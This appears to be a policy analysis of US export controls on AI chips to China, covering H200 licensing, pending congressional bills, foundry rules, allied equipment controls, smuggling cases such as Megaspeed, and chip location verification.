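By May no approved chips had shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. This was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

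Beijing also limited imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The quarter's $2.4 billion in sales can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because it would cover only about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Selling all 600,000 for that amount would mean a price of $4,000 each.

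On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether sales might resume. Nvidia had also asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, but the administration did not approve the request (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

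### Whether to sell to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China has about half of the world's AI researchers and that the United States should want them to build on American technology. Companies that have written their programs for Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch to another maker. On this argument, if Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Chinese chipmakers will get that business and can use the revenue to improve their products. Huang also has a commercial interest in selling to China, a market he valued at $50 billion in 2025. Kessler similarly argued that the H200 policy would strengthen the American technology industry.

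The administration also argued that the chips it allowed were generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and Tom's Hardware judges the H200 fully capable of training modern large models.

Supporters of denying licences want to preserve the American lead. At a hearing in January, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" China would probably overtake the United States in AI. Lawmakers and expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to pull ahead with its own technology, but all of them thought more American chips could greatly help its AI and military plans, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

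In April, after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, two House chairmen said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), gives no public evidence for this claim.

Sales make China dependent only if its companies buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, and Beijing has tried to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service notes that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as domestic firms catch up. When the H200 became available, Chinese regulators considered letting companies import it only if they also invested in Chinese chips. Under such terms, American chips would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from its chipmakers, so the sales would do little to create dependence.

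This doesn't prove that denial works, because a ban also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, and it gains the United States little time if they can soon produce enough good chips. Much of the dispute depends on how quickly the chipmakers can do that. If it will take them many years, each H200 sold gives China computing power it could not otherwise have had.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

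The Commerce Department can currently allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump approved exports of the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill's procedure to congressional oversight of arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before allowing chips at least as capable as the H20 to be sold to adversaries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to block the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

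The bill has since grown stricter. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that it is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Negotiators have not published the final text, so it isn't clear which description fits it. The bill also has provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House supplied some of the language. As of November, the White House had not endorsed the bill.

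BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them from China, so the bar would change little at first. It would mainly stop this president or the next from reversing the policy as quickly as the administration did for the H20 and H200. The bar as Eastland describes it would not apply to the H200, because that chip is a generation older than Blackwell. Congress's power to review exports would matter more for the H200.

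Congressional leaders want to pass the AI Overwatch Act and two other bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The Chip Security Act would require ways to track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version contained all three chip measures by November. Support for the measures grew that month after reports that US intelligence suspected a woman close to Huang of working for China, a claim Beijing rejects. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding chip restrictions. Nvidia, which had long resisted tighter controls, signalled that it was open to supporting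 limits on sales to US adversaries, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to include the measures in the final bill. As of 4 December none of the three was law. Negotiators still had to release the text, both houses to pass it and the president to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but negotiators can still remove individual measures. In 2025 they removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

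## States that control the chip supply chain

An American export licence matters to a Chinese buyer only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent chip elsewhere. American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan and memory from South Korea. To keep such chips from China, the United States needs either the help of those governments or a law that binds their companies without it, and it relies on both.

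### The chokepoints in order of production

The shares below are for 2024 or 2025.

| Step | Main firms | State with jurisdiction | Main control on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory | United States | US licence for advanced AI chips |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, with about three-quarters of the market | United States | US licence for software for the newest transistors |
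| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines; Nikon also makes older types | Netherlands, Japan | Dutch and Japanese licences |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | US and Japanese licences |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced fabrication capacity | Taiwan | US licence for AI chips made abroad |
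| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (more than half the market), Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | US licence, including for memory made in South Korea |

Chip engineers rely on design software because they cannot place billions of transistors by hand. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department required the three leading suppliers of this software to get a licence for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to resume approving rare earth exports.

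ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Chinese chipmakers instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which focus light through a film of water to print finer lines. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses ASML and Nikon immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In April 2026 no Chinese firm had an equivalent machine proven for mass production.

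In 2023 the Netherlands began restricting exports of some DUV machines, and Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. That October the United States widened its own equipment controls, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, according to Mondaq. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US controls to more equipment made abroad. It exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so those two governments still decide most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell.

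Taiwan has its own export controls, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies its exporters need a licence to supply. But the United States sets the performance limits that stop TSMC from making AI chips for other Chinese customers.

The December 2024 rule also controls high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding Samsung and SK Hynix parts in Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was an older type, and Huawei may have bought it before the control took effect, so the finding is better evidence that China depends on Korean suppliers than that the rule was broken.

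### How US law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad, even if they contain no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* gives the legal definition of a direct product as the "immediate product" made directly with a technology or piece of software. The rule also covers a factory's output if a major component of the factory, meaning equipment essential for production, is itself a direct product of American technology.

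Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre AI chip with a TPP of 8,000 and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Four questions determine whether TSMC may deliver it:

1. **Is it a controlled type of chip?** Its TPP puts it in 3A090.a, the strictest category.
2. **Did American technology produce it?** TSMC's factories contain American machines. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* gives this as the reason that its Taiwanese operations come under US export law. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, although a Chinese company designed it and a Taiwanese company made it.
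3. **Where is it going, and for whom?** Since 2023 the direct product rule has applied the same headquarters test as the licence rules, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. Sending the chips to the company's branch in Germany would therefore make no difference.
4. **Will BIS grant a licence?** TSMC would have to apply, and BIS would presume denial.

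According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) remains subject to them inside a foreign-made board or server. TSMC therefore could not avoid the rule by building the chips into servers first. The remote access rule of November 2026 also kept the direct product rule's worldwide scope, which the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced. Morrison Foerster calls that a major development.

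BIS can fine a company that breaks the rules. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million over allegations that they had sent controlled chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company without a licence. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) ranks this among the largest penalties BIS has imposed. A foreign firm without American offices would be harder to fine, but the United States could cut off its supply of American tools, software and parts, which no leading chipmaker can easily do without.

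### The foundry presumption

TSMC can answer the first of the four questions only if it knows what the chip can do. A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, usually learns this from its customer, and a customer who wants a banned chip has a reason to understate its performance.

In autumn 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, made by TSMC. Huawei was already on the US blacklist. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC had reportedly made nearly three million of these chips. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC might pay $1 billion or more to settle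 the matter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to prevent this in 2023 by telling foundries to investigate any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) explains why that test was too weak. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package them into a controlled chip. Contracts could bar the foundry from studying the design file, which is an uncertain guide to performance anyway.

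The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with a non-planar transistor design, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The exporter could rebut this in three ways:

- **The designer is trustworthy.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. It also accepted "authorized" designers from Taiwan and many allied countries, if they had no parent company in a restricted country and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
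- **The foundry vouches for the chip.** It could package the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- **An approved packaging company vouches for the chip.** BIS named 24 such companies, which could make the same attestation.

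The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 400 square millimetres counts as 40 billion, regardless of the number in the design file. The count covers every die in the package, so two dies of 20 billion each count as 40 billion. An H100, a leading AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, well above the limit.

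The remote access rule removes the second and third ways for designers located in, or with owners in, certain countries, including China and the five countries to which the rule extended the licence requirement. According to National Law Review, these designers must now generally be approved or authorised, but those with a Chinese parent company are not eligible for either status.

The change makes it harder to disguise an AI chip, but it also burdens companies with ordinary designs. Previously, a Chinese phone company could have had TSMC make and package a processor with 19 billion transistors, and TSMC's transistor count would have rebutted the presumption. That count no longer does so, and TSMC would apparently need a licence.

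Some friendly countries also face new obstacles. The rule requires a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The authorised category is due to shrink after 31 December 2026, when designers will count as authorised only for 180 days after applying for approval. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed this change from 13 April.

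### The Match Act

Export controls on chips lose their value if China can make equivalent chips, and for now it needs foreign equipment to do so. The Match Act, which congressional leaders want to add to the defence bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict that equipment as tightly as the United States does.

The allies differ most over servicing machines already in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill's sponsors say that Chinese firms buy tools for older factories and then move them to advanced ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports.

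As amended in April, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also name five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and cover all their factories and affiliates, so moving a tool between factories would no longer avoid the controls. Because these restrictions would be in a statute, a president could not relax them as part of a trade deal.

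The bill would first give US agencies 60 days to identify the equipment and factories it covers, and give the allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If the allies refused, the Commerce Department would have to extend the foreign direct product rule to their equipment. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all depend to some extent on American technology, so the United States could claim jurisdiction over them in the same way as over TSMC's chips.

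Negotiators have since softened the terms on servicing restricted machines. Earlier provisions would have forbidden it, but Eastland reports that companies would now need American permission. The Commerce Department could still stop most maintenance by rarely granting permission, or leave things much as they are by granting it readily.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch foreign ministry accepts limits on exports to China but insists on setting them itself. Stanciuc reports that a ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". Japan has also written its own equipment rules and still lets its companies service machines in China.

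ASML's objection is partly commercial. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. IO+ also reports that Chinese decrees penalise firms for obeying foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished in China for complying with American law.

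ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. That is plausible for the tools that deposit and etch thin layers on a wafer, because ChinaTalk judges Chinese versions to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require. It is less convincing for ASML's own immersion lithography machines, because Chinese firms already have a strong incentive to build one and none has a proven one in volume production.

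American toolmakers resent having given up servicing work in China that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. The Match Act would end that disadvantage by restricting those competitors too.

### How far China could replace foreign help

Supporters of the Match Act expect its limits on servicing to have the largest effect. Advanced chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and new parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing.

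ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and were hired in China, and they could keep doing the same work for local employers at higher pay.

Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a special laser, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. The bill left unclear whether those suppliers could still deliver if ASML could not service the machine. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts. So the servicing limits would probably raise costs and reduce output at first, then matter less as Chinese firms learned to make the parts.

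### China's hold on minerals

China controls a chokepoint in the supply of certain metals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include powerful magnets for electric vehicles and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which some semiconductors contain. It has much less control over antimony, mining 36% of the world's output.

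Beijing has used this position repeatedly since the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024.

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
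| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods made with Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 measure copied the American approach by controlling goods made outside China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, and China then suspended the measure for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months. Later that month, China did the same for its suspended ban on exports of gallium and related materials. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) explains that exporters may not supply those materials to US military users even while the ban is suspended.

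China's export controls helped press Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). One example is the reversal on design software that July. Another is the suspension of a September 2025 BIS rule that extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after the two presidents met, according to the Federal Register (2025).

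It is harder to say whether fear of retaliation explains other decisions. ChinaTalk observed in June 2026 that the United States had not substantially updated its controls on chips and equipment since December 2024. The Trump administration also had commercial reasons not to tighten them, since it wanted Nvidia to sell more chips to China.

China's leverage has not prevented every new control. The US Commerce Department announced the remote access rule days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause on the gallium ban.

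The United States and China would both find their suppliers hard to replace. Rare-earth refining uses well-known chemistry, so other countries could rebuild the industry with enough money and several years. To replace ASML, China would have to develop a machine that no other company has ever sold. The United States and its allies therefore probably have the advantage in a long dispute, but China can do more damage in the next few years.

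If the Match Act becomes law by the end of December, the allies will have until around the middle of 2027 to adopt matching controls. China's suspensions of its mineral controls end in January, so Beijing could restore them months before the United States imposed its own rules on Dutch and Japanese machines.

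## Smuggling, and checking where chips are

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can make, but a buyer in China may still get an American chip from someone who bought it legally elsewhere. Nvidia can't easily detect such diversion, because it sells many chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the servers to data centres, sometimes through distributors.

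### How many chips reach China unlawfully

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025, its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on reported cases and other indirect evidence. Their median is close to the 150,000 chips that Tencent's licences later covered, but smuggled chips go to many separate buyers, so most are probably never used together in one training run.

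A month later the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is between 17,000 and 33,000 chips. At the same rate, 67,000 to 133,000 chips would reach China in a year, somewhat below the CNAS median. The newspaper's figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the CNAS estimate.

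Investigators can document far less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through trade routes in the region in transactions between 2022 and 2025. That is a few hundred to a few thousand chips, depending on the models. Either most of the trade does not appear in such records or the larger estimates are too high. US prosecutors have accused 17 people in six investigations of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, which supports the first explanation.

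Sales figures are a poor guide to smuggling. Nvidia has billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a Singaporean official said in early 2025 that chips shipped there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Many companies pay through a Singapore office for servers that go elsewhere, so counting the difference as smuggling would greatly overestimate it.

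The licences for the H200 have made evidence of smuggling harder to interpret, because a Hopper-generation Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre may now have arrived lawfully. The United States has never approved the sale of Blackwell data-centre chips to China, so any found there can't have arrived lawfully.

### From a suspicious order to a prosecution

Enforcement begins with what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately chose not to look. An exporter that suspects a Malaysian buyer will send servers on to China therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

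BIS publishes lists of red flags, signs that should make an exporter investigate before it ships. Its May 2025 guidance named several for AI chips, including a customer that bought no such chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. A red flag doesn't prove that anyone is breaking the law, and many honest companies have entered the business since 2022. But an exporter that can't find an innocent explanation should hold the order or ask BIS for guidance or a licence.

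After chips have shipped, BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer to see whether the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork. Checks abroad require the host government's cooperation.

If BIS still has doubts, the government can put the buyer on the Entity List, and exporters then need a licence for the sales the listing specifies. Listing a company takes much less evidence than a criminal case, because the government needs only specific facts suggesting that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company by majority vote.

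Punishment is the last and slowest step. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, without showing that the exporter meant to break the law. For a criminal conviction, the Justice Department must prove that the accused acted wilfully, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

BIS has few people for this work. It had between 500 and 600 staff in 2025, and critics often noted that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. With so few officers abroad, BIS relies heavily on exporters to check their own customers. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before, to run the whole export-control system, from processing licences to investigating violations.

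### The March 2026 indictment

In a case that the Justice Department brought in March 2026, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia acted as an intermediary and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and some then went on to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of deceiving inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims.

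The intermediary allegedly spent $2.5 billion, and prosecutors say hardware worth $510 million reached China in those few weeks. If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in three to five weeks. The $510 million is also more than twice what BIS receives in a year.

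The AI Diffusion Rule may help explain the dates. Companies expected to have to comply with it from 15 May 2025, which gave buyers in Southeast Asia a reason to take delivery before then.

The allegations also illustrate a weakness of end-use checks. An inspector who visits once learns only what is in the building that day. If the prosecutors are right, even what the inspector sees can be misleading, so inspectors need a way to tell whether the machines on display are the ones the exporter sold.

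### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that provides computing power from Nvidia chips in data centres. It was founded in 2023, and by the end of 2024 its assets had grown about 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press. C4ADS has linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. A new company with such large orders fits the pattern that BIS later called a red flag, although the AI boom has also produced lawful companies that grew very quickly.

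US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped restricted chips reach China. In a joint statement in mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out what followed. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges and didn't specify which items or rules were involved.

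Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported chips to China, and in November 2026 that it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously". It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Before he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, returning after 11 days, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed has published a count that outsiders could check.

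Singapore's police began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 to find out whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. A year later they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over inaccurate declarations. But they gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

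#### The dispute in Washington

American officials disagree about why the government didn't act against Megaspeed sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. It is unclear whether all four agencies sit on the committee that votes on the Entity List. If they do, they had enough votes to list Megaspeed, so the proposal may never have come to a vote.

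Senator Maria Cantwell also accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list, and asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement does not answer either point.

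Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a further account of the case from the New York Times, which cited unnamed officials. According to that account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. If it did, part of the delay may have been routine, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back while they build a criminal case. But pausing the investigation wouldn't by itself have prevented the government from restricting new sales.

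IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that the government placed Megaspeed on a trade blacklist before the end of November, citing a significant risk of involvement in diversion. That wording resembles the legal test for the Entity List and isn't a finding that the company smuggled anything.

#### The rack in Shanghai

In November Bloomberg found documents showing that Blackwell hardware had reached a data centre in Shanghai. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged one of Nvidia's GB300 racks as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the bank's filing included a serial number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more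 than 1,500 kilograms. It is one of the systems Jensen Huang had described as too big to smuggle. Its aggregate TPP is about a third of the 12 million in the remote access rule.

Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of "ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site. The filings cover only equipment that companies pledged for loans, so they don't show how many other restricted chips the data centre contains.

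Gigabyte later confirmed that the hardware had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. A serial number had linked a rack in Shanghai to its maker within weeks of the filing, but it couldn't show who had moved the rack or when.

### What transit states do

Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. A server maker that must obey US law asks its customer to state who will use the machines and where, and a false answer can be fraud under Singaporean law.

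Singapore's police used this approach in February 2025, when they raided 22 sites after an anonymous tip-off and charged three men with fraud or conspiracy to commit fraud. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that prosecutors accused the men of making false statements to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and the law minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". By July 2026 Singapore had charged four individuals and companies over server purchases.

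Singapore needs records from both the country that sold a server and the country that received it to prove where the server went. In the Megaspeed investigation, it asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro. It says it received little help, despite repeating the request to the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It also says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed at the June 2025 check, four months into its own investigation. Better cooperation between the two governments would have cost far less than any new tracking technology.

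Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to obtain a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days before they export American AI chips or move them through the country. This gives officials a chance to stop a shipment, but only if the company reports it. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies in Malaysia buy its chips. With a list of buyers, the government could ask each one to show its chips without waiting for someone to declare an export.

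Transit states have mixed incentives to check American chips strictly. They want data centres and trade, and the checks serve an American policy, but they also want to keep buying the chips. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries gives them a stronger reason to cooperate. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which hurts lawful buyers as well as smugglers.

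### Measuring distance with a signal

A government could learn of a diverted chip sooner if it could check the chip's location remotely. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the time between the two:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Light travels faster through air or empty space, which raises the absolute limit to about 1,500 kilometres.

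Suppose a server in Singapore is checking whether a data centre is in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. The nearest large Chinese city, Sanya, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule it out. A server in Hanoi is about 330 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so ruling out Nanning would require a reply within about three milliseconds at fibre speed. The method therefore needs trusted servers close to the data centres, particularly near the Chinese border.

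Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment takes time to pass messages along, so an inspector shouldn't treat a slow reply as evidence of smuggling.

The server must also identify which chip replied. One way is to give each chip a secret digital key that can't be copied. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A fast reply with a valid signature proves that this chip was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It does not reveal who was using the chip or what for. If no reply comes, the chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or on a network without an internet connection.

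### Audits and inventories

A location check answers only one of the questions an enforcement agency has. Site audits and inventories answer others.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | A particular chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Who uses the chip; why a chip fails to reply |
| Site audit | Servers with the right serial numbers are in the building, and who operates them | Anything that happens after the inspectors leave |
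| Owner's inventory | Which chips the owner says it has, and where | False or outdated entries, unless someone compares them with other records |

An audit doesn't have to cover every machine. Suppose a data centre bought 1,000 servers and 50 of them are missing. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the supplier's sales records and ask to see those servers, they have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The inspectors must choose the numbers themselves, because the owner would choose servers it still had.

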